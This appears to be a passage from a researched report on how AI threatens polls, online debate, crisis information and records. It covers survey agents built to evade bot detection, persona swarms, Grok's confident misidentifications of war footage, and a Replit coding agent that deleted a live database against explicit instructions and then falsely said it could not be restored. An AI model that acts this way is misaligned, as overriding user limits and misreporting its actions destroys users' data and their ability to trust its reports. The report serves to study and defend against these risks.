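More generally, let *d* be the true lead as a share of the sample and *f* the share of all answers that are false. If every false answer favours the trailing side, the poll shows a lead of (1 − *f*)*d* − *f*, which falls to zero when *f* = *d*/(1 + *d*).

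| True lead | False respondents per 1,000 genuine ones for a tie | False share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5 points | 50 | 4.8% |
| 10 points | 100 | 9.1% |

Westwood made a similar calculation for seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents each, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 false respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

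A careful reader would already treat a 510 to 490 result in a poll of 1,000 as a tie, because the margin of error on the lead is about 6 points. False answers do more damage when people average several polls to get a more precise estimate. Averaging ten such polls cuts that margin to about 2 points because random errors partly cancel out, but false answers that all favor the same side don't. In Westwood's simulation, an attacker could make a narrow lead look like a tie with fewer than 30 false answers per sample of 1,500 in only five of ten polls.

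The attacker first has to get the agents invited. If a pollster invites people at random from a panel with 100,000 genuine members, the attacker would need about 2,100 fake accounts to get 21 false answers per 1,000 genuine ones. If only one genuine member in ten responds to an invitation while the agents always do, 210 would be enough.

Agents used to fill in surveys for money can distort a poll even when they aren't meant to promote a candidate. Without any partisan instruction, Westwood's agent chose the Democrat for president in 2028 in 56.3 per cent of trials and the Republican in 38.3 per cent, although its invented people included only somewhat more Democrats than Republicans. If such agents supplied 6 per cent of the answers, a poll of a tied race would show a Democratic lead of about one point.

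### What tests of real survey panels have found

Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not measure how many agents are on real panels. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he and others confuse three things: a person who asks a chatbot to help word an answer, a person who gives an agent a link to a survey, and an agent that operates on a panel without human help. An agent of the last kind would have to build up a credible account history while the panel company watched for coordinated activity, and Westwood did not test whether one could. PNAS rejected the reply, and two of its five authors have worked for or advised the survey company Prolific, but the criticism is sound. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is only partly right, because he published the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them.

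Some early reports of AI agents on real panels also rested on weak evidence. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested that bots might already have entered one of their datasets from Prolific. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they agree with another researcher, who showed that their statistical markers could not establish this.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific. The study flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human, but around 16 per cent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that the lead author suspects scripted bots rather than chatbots. Westwood objects that nobody outside Prolific can check its detection tool.

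The best evidence so far comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five that many or most agents failed and almost no humans did. The most effective test checked for typing that was too fast or too even, or for pasting that did not fit human behaviour. Another hid an instruction in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five tests. On seven online platforms, the figure ranged from 6.0 per cent on Prolific, which was not significantly different from the in-person group, to 41.0 per cent on MTurk.

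Some of these failures may come from people who paste in text or look up answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 per cent of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. But the contamination can affect results, whoever causes it. When Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the MTurk sample gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for the in-person group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the suspect responses.

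Commercial agents using improved versions of Westwood's prompt without human help failed the tests every time. One agent escaped detection completely, but its designer knew the tests and could practise on them. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for humans, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent could not earn money. This is reassuring about fraud for profit but less so about political manipulation, because completing 21 surveys would cost only about $131. The attacker would still need accounts and advance knowledge of the tests, so Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing the tests.

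The tests are also better at removing suspect answers than at proving that a panel is free of artificial participants. False answers making up 2 per cent of a sample can reverse a two-point lead, but 2.4 per cent of genuine people also fail the tests. Unless pollsters discard everyone who fails, they could therefore mistake a small, well-directed attack for ordinary human failures.

### Personas that appear to agree

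Online debates have weaker checks than survey panels, and people often judge opinion there by how many others seem to agree. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

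An AI-run persona could spend months in a town's online group discussing football and roadworks. When its operator wants to stop a building project, the persona objects to the cost, a second raises concerns about traffic, and a third says it used to support the plan. If residents respond well to the traffic argument, other personas repeat it. To the residents, this looks like several strangers reaching the same view independently. Older botnets posted near-identical messages, and detection systems still generally look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. Personas with different styles and posting times are harder to catch this way.

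The evidence from real campaigns is much more limited. Schroeder and colleagues cite deepfakes and fabricated news outlets in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which relied mostly on people. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their study of persuasion, cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations have begun using AI to converse with members of the public.

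None of this is a swarm in the full sense. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on Africa, distinguishes swarms from automated botnets and from synthetic personas that humans still direct. It finds that the components of swarms are emerging, but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous networks are widely used. Schroeder and colleagues predict that swarms will test millions of small variations of a message, create the appearance of agreement across political divides and harass critics until they withdraw from public life. They say these harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate content, and that people may respond by relying more on verified news outlets or moving to smaller groups.

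### Why false agreement matters even if nobody changes their mind

People often decide whether to speak or act by estimating how many others will join them. Suppose 60 per cent of a town's residents want to pay for a flood barrier, but each will campaign for it only if most others seem to agree. In the town's online group, 60 people support the barrier and 40 oppose it. Then a swarm of AI-run accounts adds 60 opponents, so support appears to be 60 out of 160, or 37.5 per cent. Residents who take the group at face value now expect to lose, so they don't campaign. Their opinion of the barrier hasn't changed, but a false belief about what other residents think keeps them from doing something that most of them want.

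Removing the fake accounts may not fix this immediately. If half the supporters have stopped posting by then, 30 real supporters and 40 opponents will still be posting, so the council will see a majority against the barrier.

The mere suspicion of a swarm also makes genuine agreement less informative. Suppose ten strangers report that a bridge is unsafe, and that each is independently right 70 per cent of the time. If the bridge was as likely to be safe as unsafe beforehand, their agreement raises the odds that it is unsafe to (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten accounts belong to one operator who would make this claim whether or not it was true. The odds become

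(0.9 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 1.25 to 1

Unanimity becomes a reason for suspicion, because ten fallible people rarely all agree, while a swarm can agree every time. Even a 1 per cent chance of a swarm would reduce the odds to about 3.8 to 1. The example is extreme, because real witnesses can send photographs and officials can inspect the bridge. But officials then have to spend time checking a warning they could previously have acted on.

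### How persuasive AI is in conversation

Artificial participants may also change what people think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

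| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, compared with control | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

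AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made more false claims.

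A persona in a swarm that poses as an ordinary resident would give itself away if it answered every comment with 300 words in under a second. If it writes only as fast as a person, the study suggests that it persuades about as well as a very good human debater. An operator would gain mainly from running thousands of these conversations at once.

The experiments do not show that such a campaign would work. The researchers paid people to take part, and the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A real campaign has to reach people who may ignore it and who also hear from opponents, friends and the news. No one tested the effect of several personas agreeing with one another. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect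 was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. Repeated conversations might sustain the change, but that is untested.

### Personhood credentials and offline recruitment

One way to limit artificial participants is to make people prove that they are human without making them give their names. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, examine privacy-preserving tools for this purpose. A credential of this kind could work in three steps:

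1. **Issue.** A woman goes to an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that she is a real person and has not had a credential before. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it digitally without seeing it.
2. **Proof.** When a website asks whether she is human, her phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a secret signed by a recognised issuer. The proof reveals neither the secret nor her name.
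3. **One credential per person.** Her phone combines the secret with the website's name to produce a code. The code is always the same on that site, so she cannot open a second account there unnoticed. It is different on every other site, so websites cannot use it to link her accounts.

The system limits how many accounts each person can have, but it doesn't show who writes the messages, because an account holder could still let a chatbot use the account. Westwood raises the same problem with identity checks for surveys, which can confirm that a human starts a questionnaire but not that a human completes it.

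Requiring a credential could also distort measures of public opinion by excluding people who have no identity documents or suitable phone, or who avoid the authorities. Suppose 5 per cent of a population lack the credential and 70 per cent of them support a proposal, while everyone else is evenly divided. True support is 51 per cent, but a poll that requires the credential would show 50. This one-point error is as large as the one that 20 false respondents cause in the poll of 1,000.

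Issuers would have the power to refuse credentials to opponents or create thousands for people who do not exist. Privacy protections for users would make these fake credentials hard for outsiders to find. Websites could accept credentials from several issuers to depend less on any one, but someone with credentials from five issuers might then be able to open five accounts.

People can also steal credentials or rent them out. A market for survey accounts already exists. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell MTurk worker numbers. If renting a credential cost £50, credentials for a swarm of 5,000 personas would cost £250,000, which might deter many operators, but the 21 needed to reverse the lead in the poll would cost £1,050.

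Recruiting poll respondents offline protects better against this attack. In address-based sampling, a survey firm chooses home addresses at random and invites the people who live there, for example by letter. Westwood thinks this method is probably immune because attackers cannot sign themselves up. In a country with 30 million households, someone who controlled 100 addresses would have about a one in thirty chance of receiving any of 10,000 letters. The method is slower and usually costs more, and many people do not reply. Those who do may still ask a chatbot for help, but that would not give an attacker control of other households' answers.

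Anyone can join an online debate, so organizers can't choose the participants at random. Requiring credentials could at least make a swarm of artificial participants more expensive. A council that only wants to know how many residents support a flood barrier doesn't need credentials, because it can send letters to a random sample of homes.

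## Fabricated images and chatbot errors in the first hours of a crisis

In the first hours of a missile attack, people have to judge the situation from whatever pictures reach them, before reporters or officials have confirmed much. AI can distort this early evidence in three ways. People can use it to fabricate images of events that never happened. A chatbot can give a wrong answer to people who ask whether an image is real. And people can dismiss a genuine image as fake because they know convincing fakes exist. Researchers call the advantage someone gains from such a dismissal the liar's dividend. All three distortions occurred in the wars in Iran in June 2025 and spring 2026.

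### The June 2025 war between Israel and Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking group, expected people to pass off old footage as new, as they had in earlier conflicts. According to its account in EDMO's *The First AI War*, it found no such footage at first because Iranians were posting so many graphic pictures of their own. Instead, people labelled authentic photos as fake. Some claimed that a photo of a corpse in the rubble in Tehran had been taken in Syria.

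After Iran fired missiles back, AI-generated videos of damage in Israel began to spread. One appeared to show the ruins of Tel Aviv's airport and drew millions of views on the social network X. Many users asked Grok, X's built-in chatbot, whether such videos were real. Since March, they had been able to ask by tagging Grok in a public reply, so anyone reading the thread could see the answer.

*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, analysed about 130,000 posts. About a third of Grok's posts responded to requests for verification, and the lab identified two AI-generated videos that Grok wrongly labelled as real (Euronews, 2025). Its answers on whether an airport had been destroyed alternated between yes and no, sometimes within the same minute (Al-Monitor, 2025). The answers became more consistent when Grok drew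 on Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts, but some still contradicted each other (Michigan Public, 2025). The study came out on 24 June, the day a ceasefire began.

DFRLab measured what Grok wrote, but not what readers did as a result. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) comes closer to describing a change in behaviour. It reports that many Iranians did not know what to believe, that some assumed the government was exaggerating the danger until they saw the damage themselves, and that people were suspicious of Israel's evacuation warnings. AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated alongside the real ones.

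They give no figures for how many people stayed in danger because of this, and much of the distrust had older causes. The Iranian state had lied to its citizens for decades. The Israeli warnings were often vague or inaccurate, or came in the middle of the night during an internet blackout. The fake alerts probably made the situation worse, but it's impossible to tell by how much.

### The Minab school strike

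The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Videos of the ruined building spread on X within hours, and users again asked Grok where the footage came from.

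*Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) reconstructs Grok's answers about one video. Grok first attributed it to the Taliban's 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. When a user asked for proof, Grok linked to an NBC report whose pictures looked nothing like the video, then insisted that the two matched. It told other users that the video showed a 2021 attack on a school in Kabul, and told others, correctly, that it showed Minab. Grok gave all three answers within about a day, each in very confident terms. The reporter Nilo Tabrizy had identified the building's exact location in Minab on 28 February, so the right answer was already public.

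Grok's errors gave people a reason to reject accurate reporting. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes how X users used them to accuse RTVE, Spain's public broadcaster, and other outlets of publishing a fake. Grok's answers remained wrong for hours and described the media reports as a hoax. Journalists at the Spanish news agency EFE also complained that Grok had described their video as old. According to a column in Ara (2026), which gives no measurements, the later correction did not go viral.

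Several other false claims about the strike spread in the following days:

| False claim | Type of error | What was true | Who spread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the ruined school comes from Peshawar or Kabul | Chatbot error | It showed Minab | X users who trusted Grok |
| A photo of rows of graves is AI-generated | Genuine evidence dismissed | The photo was authentic | Iranian opposition accounts abroad |
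| A photo shows the Iranian missile that hit the school | Real photo with a false caption | It came from Zanjan, over 1,300 km away | Social media users who blamed Iran |
| A photo shows a pupil's blood-spattered schoolbag | Fabricated evidence | Someone made it with Google's AI | Iran's embassy in Austria |
| A photo shows parents leaning over body bags | Fabricated evidence | The image was fake, although the strike was real | A British MP, among many others |

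The account of the graves comes from Alimardani and Rigot. Thai PBS's *Images of alleged IRGC missile on Minab's school* traced the missile photo by comparing its buildings and mountains with online maps. Full Fact, which examined the body-bag image, names the MP as Zarah Sultana. Fact-checkers had exposed the schoolbag image within the first five days of the war. The photo of the graves came into doubt twice, because Grok also told some users that it was from Jakarta, according to ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026).

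Use of the chatbot grew while it was making these errors. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* counts 1.8 million mentions of Grok on 28 February, 42 per cent above the daily average, though that figure covers every subject. On 5 March X's owner, Elon Musk, encouraged people to fact-check posts with Grok. A few days later it identified a fire at Glasgow's main railway station as one in Tel Aviv. It also attributed real footage of burning drainage canals in Tehran to a 2017 wildfire in California, and did not change that answer even after X's head of product pointed it to a correction.

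RTÉ also reports that false claims circulating on X appear to have shaped some of Grok's answers about the school. If so, anyone who can fill a thread with artificial personas may be able to influence the chatbot that others use to check that thread.

Some of Grok's answers were accurate. ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, found that Grok cited the fact-checkers' work 147 times on the first day of the war and 560 times by the ceasefire on 8 April. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) includes examples of these replies that gave users an accurate account of Minab. ASL19's count covers only replies that mention Factnameh, and the lists of errors cover only answers that someone noticed were wrong, so neither gives an error rate for the war as a whole.

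The errors do not seem to have changed any government decision. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced a formal investigation in March. President Trump said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. By late September the Pentagon had not published the investigation's results or publicly accepted responsibility. The public lacked an official answer because the government withheld what it knew. Confusion over the videos may have made it easier for the government to stay silent, but nobody has shown that it did.

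### Fabricated photos in news agencies' databases

Newspapers and broadcasters can protect their audiences from fakes on social media only if they don't publish fakes themselves. *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) traces how several of them came to publish fakes. The Iranian agency SalamPix supplied pictures to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them on to larger photo agencies in the Netherlands and Germany. Newsrooms then took them from those agencies' databases.

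In early March the Dutch agency ANP removed about 1,000 pictures related to Iran because it suspected that some were AI-manipulated. RTL Nieuws found three of them in its own coverage, and Der Spiegel and Deutsche Welle found others in theirs. One fake showed an armed man supposedly shooting at protesters in Tehran on 8 January, so it had been available to newsrooms for up to two months. Others showed supposed bomb damage. Many photo agencies then blocked SalamPix or told customers to stop using its pictures, the clearest change in institutional behaviour that fabricated images caused during this war.

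Each newsroom relied on the agency that supplied the pictures to have checked them. German law generally allows media to assume that material from recognised agencies is authentic. This saves everyone from repeating the same checks, and Deutsche Welle, which receives an average of 140,000 agency images a day, could hardly repeat them all. But one failure to catch a problem early in the supply chain affected several newsrooms, and readers could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

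### Tests of the liar's dividend

On 15 March 2026, Trump tried to dismiss evidence as AI-generated when he accused Iran of using AI as a "disinformation weapon". He said that images of 250,000 Iranians at a rally for their new supreme leader were "totally AI generated" and that the event had never taken place (Cai, *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation*, Reuters, 2026). Reuters found no Western report with that crowd figure, but many news organisations had published photos of crowds at pro-government demonstrations. The number may have been false and the crowds real, but calling everything AI-generated let Trump avoid distinguishing between the two.

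Fabrications also make dismissals of genuine evidence more believable. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as evidence of the government's killing of protesters in January. Fact-checkers exposed it. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the fake helped the Iranian government, which could point to it when dismissing genuine records of the killings. Those records were already scarce because guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had filmed the protests.

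The main experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend*, a 2025 paper in the American Political Science Review by the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real politician's misconduct from a text or a video, and most then saw an invented response, chosen at random. In some responses the politician called the story false and stressed how hard it is to know what is true. In others he blamed his opponents for the lie, or apologized. Some participants saw no response. Everyone then stated how much they supported the politician.

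Falsely calling a report fake raised a politician's support among voters of different parties, and by more than apologizing or staying silent did. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and it did not lower people's general trust in the media. The data predate tools that generate realistic video from a sentence of text, so video may protect against false denials less well today.

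John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested a related effect in two experiments in late 2020 and early 2021. They warned some participants about deepfakes (realistic AI-made videos of real people) before showing them political videos. The warning made participants more likely to believe that any video was fake, even a real one, and did not make them better at spotting manipulated videos. General advice to be suspicious can therefore create the same doubt that a liar wants.

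Neither experiment matches Minab closely. Most of the people who called the photo of the graves fake were not trying to save their own careers, and their audience already had strong feelings about the Iranian government. The experiments show that a false accusation can convince people, but not how many it convinced in this case.

### Why a good detector can still mislead

Software that detects AI-generated images seems an obvious remedy. Suppose a detector is right 90 per cent of the time on genuine images and 90 per cent of the time on fakes. How much a newsroom can trust its verdict still depends on how many of the incoming images are fake:

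| Fakes per 100 images | Genuine images that pass | Fakes that pass | Share of passed images that are genuine | Share of flagged images that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 | 1 | 99% | 50% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% | 90% |
| 90 | 9 | 9 | 50% | 99% |

An editor might check 100 images with a detector that passes 90 per cent of genuine images and catches 90 per cent of fakes, and publish only those that pass. If half the images are fake, 45 genuine images and 5 fakes pass, so 90 per cent of the published images are genuine. If 90 are fake, the same detector passes 9 genuine images and 9 fakes, so only half of the published images are genuine. To get back to 90 per cent, it would have to catch about 99 per cent of the fakes, letting through only one of the 90.

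In the first row, where only 10 images in 100 are fake, half of the images the detector flags are genuine. Tehran on 13 June 2025 was probably closer to this situation, with social media full of authentic pictures. Anyone who wanted to exploit the liar's dividend by dismissing those pictures as fake could have cited a detector's verdict. At Deutsche Welle, a detector of this quality would wrongly flag about 14,000 pictures a day even if every picture the agencies sent was real.

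Fact-checkers do better by adding evidence from outside the image. Matching the damaged school to a satellite picture of Minab doesn't depend on whether the pixels look artificial. The same method exposed the misplaced missile photo, which an AI detector should have passed because the photo was real. But this work takes skilled people, who can check only a few of the images that arrive in the first hours.

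### Signed provenance with C2PA

Another approach is to record where a picture came from when someone takes it. Provenance means checkable information about a file's origin and later changes. The main technical standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It works in three steps:

1. **Capture.** The camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image data. It combines the hash with details such as the time and the device, and signs them with a secret digital key. This signed record, called a manifest, travels with the photo.
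2. **Editing.** If a picture editor crops the photo, compatible software records the change in a new signed manifest that refers back to the old one. An AI image generator can likewise add a manifest stating that it made the picture.
3. **Display.** A website or app recomputes the hash, verifies the signatures and checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted ones. If everything matches, it can show the reader the photo's history. If someone has changed the pixels without recording it, the check fails.

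Many pictures never get a manifest. Leica, Sony and Nikon have built the standard into some cameras, and Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, signs photos by default, but a witness in a town like Minab is likely to have an older or cheaper phone. Someone who wants to deceive people can use an image generator that adds no label. So a missing signature is not a sign that a picture is fake. If the public came to treat it as one, witnesses with the most basic equipment would find it hardest to prove what they had seen.

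Manifests are also lost when someone takes a screenshot, and many platforms strip them when they compress an upload. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a labelled AI-generated video to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. Alimardani and Rigot therefore want platforms to preserve provenance on upload, and devices and editing software to add it by default.

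Even an intact signature does not prove that a picture's caption is true. The photo of the missile in Zanjan that people used to blame Iran for Minab could have had a valid signature. The signed data would have exposed the lie only if the photographer had chosen to include the location. A camera can also sign a genuine photograph of a fake image on a screen. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates in 2025 after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image it had not taken.

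Location data can also endanger the person who recorded it. Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as Proofmode and Tella, which let witnesses encrypt their evidence and choose what identifying details to attach.

Google's SynthID watermark is a hidden pattern in the pixels of images that Google's AI produces, so it can survive when a platform deletes the manifest. A Spanish fact-checker used it to confirm that the embassy's schoolbag image was fake. However, an image without this mark may still come from another company's generator.

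Lawmakers have begun to require labels on AI-generated content. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025. The European Union's AI Act has required people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes since August 2026. It also requires providers of AI generators to mark their output in machine-readable form, with extra time for generators already on the market. California has similar rules for large AI providers, and from January 2027 large online platforms there must show available provenance data and must not knowingly remove it. These laws should mainly help people identify content from companies that comply, and they should let signed photographs keep their provenance data as they spread, but they will do little to stop an anonymous propagandist abroad.

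### Whether fears about AI misinformation are overstated

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, that fears about AI-generated misinformation are overblown. They accept that AI makes false content easier to produce, but there was already far more of it than anyone could read, and most people see little of it. Those who see a lot tend to be a small group who seek it out because it fits their politics or their distrust of institutions. Demand therefore limits its reach, so more supply should have little effect. Better quality should not matter much either, since a real photo with a false caption is often convincing enough. Messages tailored to each reader would still have to reach and persuade people, which is hard.

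Much of what happened in the two wars fits this argument. The false missile photo from Minab did not involve AI, and neither did one of two videos that supposedly showed Iranian missiles hitting an American aircraft carrier. *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* (Tuquero, 2026) found that this video dated from 2025. Opponents of the Iranian government doubted evidence that helped it, and its supporters shared fakes that flattered it. BBC Verify reports that AI-generated videos and satellite images about the 2026 war drew hundreds of millions of views, but view counts do not show whether viewers believed them. Many creators posted these videos because X pays them for attention. X responded by suspending payments for 90 days to anyone who posted AI-generated war videos without saying so.

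Demand changes in a crisis, though. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* points out that at the start of a conflict people want credible information before anyone can supply it, and false content circulates in the meantime. Simon and colleagues base their case largely on how people consume news in ordinary times, when readers can usually find a reliable report if they want one. In the first hours after the Minab strike, reliable reports were few and easy to confuse with false ones.

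The argument also does not account well for the chatbot errors, which Simon and colleagues could hardly have considered in 2023. Many people asked Grok about the school to find out what was true, and it gave them a false answer. SalamPix's pictures reached readers who had chosen established news outlets. In both cases, people received false information without seeking it, so low demand for misinformation gave them little protection.

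Their argument is also mainly about whether false content persuades people, but joint action can fail even when nobody is persuaded. The two agencies in the earlier example stayed out because each doubted that the other would trust a genuine alert. A family in Tehran that couldn't tell a real evacuation warning from a fake one had a similar problem, even if it believed neither. Simon and colleagues are probably right that AI fakes have changed few people's political convictions, but that is less reassuring when people have to act on a warning within an hour.

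## Lost, withdrawn and contaminated records

After the first hours of a crisis, institutions need records to work out what happened and what they had agreed to do. In Los Angeles, two text messages narrowed a dispute that would otherwise have rested on people's memories. In September 2025, the South Korean government lost records on a far larger scale in a data centre fire. The fire is only an analogy, because AI had nothing to do with it, but AI can lead to similar losses. Agents can delete records, publishers can keep their pages out of public archives because they fear AI companies will copy them, and invented material can contaminate the records that remain.

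### The fire at South Korea's data centre

On 26 September 2025 a lithium battery exploded at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computer systems for much of South Korea's government. Workers had been replacing part of the server room's emergency power supply. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours. According to the trade publication BEST Magazine, it destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat. Together these were about 40 per cent of the systems at the service's three sites.

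Tom's Hardware reports that the disruption affected government email, the online post office, the complaints and petitions services and the 119 emergency service. The national system for reporting infectious diseases also went down, so health officials stopped receiving automatic notifications from laboratories.

Of the 96 destroyed systems, only G-Drive had no backup. Officials kept their work files in this online store, which held 858 terabytes, roughly eight years of work. Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* reports that the government considered G-Drive difficult to recover because it had not been backed up.

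Reports differ on how many people this affected. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* gives 125,000 users, while MLex's *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* refers to the files of some 750,000 people. Tom's Hardware estimates that the loss affected 17 per cent of central government officials, and 125,000 is about 17 per cent of 750,000. The larger figure therefore probably counts everyone who could have used G-Drive, and the smaller one only those who did.

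An interior ministry source told the press that G-Drive had no backup because it was too large. That is hard to accept on technical grounds, since 858 terabytes would fit on 43 hard disks of 20 terabytes each. A backup system needs more than disks, but the obstacle was more likely the cost of such a system or how G-Drive was built.

The other systems had backups, but a backup is only a copy of the data, and a service also needs machines to run on. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that only 28 of the 647 systems, or 4.3 per cent, had standby servers for a disaster. *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) reports that on 29 September the government forecast that the 96 destroyed systems would take up to a month to recover. The work took longer, and some systems were still offline in November.

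Some of the affected teams reportedly had trouble working out which files they had lost. If an office stores its only list of records with the records themselves, it loses the list when it loses the records. Its staff then have to reconstruct past decisions from old emails, paper copies and the memories of whoever still works there.

### Deletion by an AI agent

An AI agent with permission to change or delete data can destroy records much faster than a fire. One of the best-documented cases is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He described the work day by day on X.

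On about the ninth day, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had told it repeatedly to make no changes without his approval, but he had given that instruction only in conversation, and the agent still had the technical permission to run the command. The development version of the application also used the same database as the live version.

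When Lemkin asked whether he could restore the data, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked because Replit had kept earlier versions. Had he believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

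AI clearly caused this loss, but the loss was small and temporary, and it affected one business rather than an institution that others depended on. Lemkin's posts show that such a deletion can happen, but not how often. He also complained that the agent had earlier filled a database with thousands of invented people. This can be worse than deletion because plausible fake names take longer to notice than an empty database.

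Records can also become hard to find without anyone deleting them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, discusses future AI "archivists" that would sort and reorganise collections and so influence which knowledge people can still find. This is a forecast, and the paper gives no example of it happening. Ordinary backups wouldn't prevent this, since the files would still exist but be hard to find.

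### News sites that block the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive is a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine saves dated copies of web pages. If a news site changes a story without saying so, the saved copy may be the only evidence of what it said before. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argues that this record starts to disappear when publishers block the Archive.

Most news publishers that block the Internet Archive do so through a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers, or automated page collectors, that a website wants to keep away. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* reports that 241 news sites in nine countries turned away at least one of the Archive's four crawlers. By May 2026 the number had reached 382, up 59 per cent since January. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that the journalism research centre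 Nieman Lab obtained the count from a large database of robots.txt files, and that more than 340 of the sites are local.

The count is a rough guide to what the Archive is losing. It includes sites that exclude only one crawler, and much of it comes from five American media groups that control most of the regional papers involved. It also omits other restrictions, such as the Guardian's. The newspaper lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). Readers then have almost as little access as if the Archive had never saved the articles.

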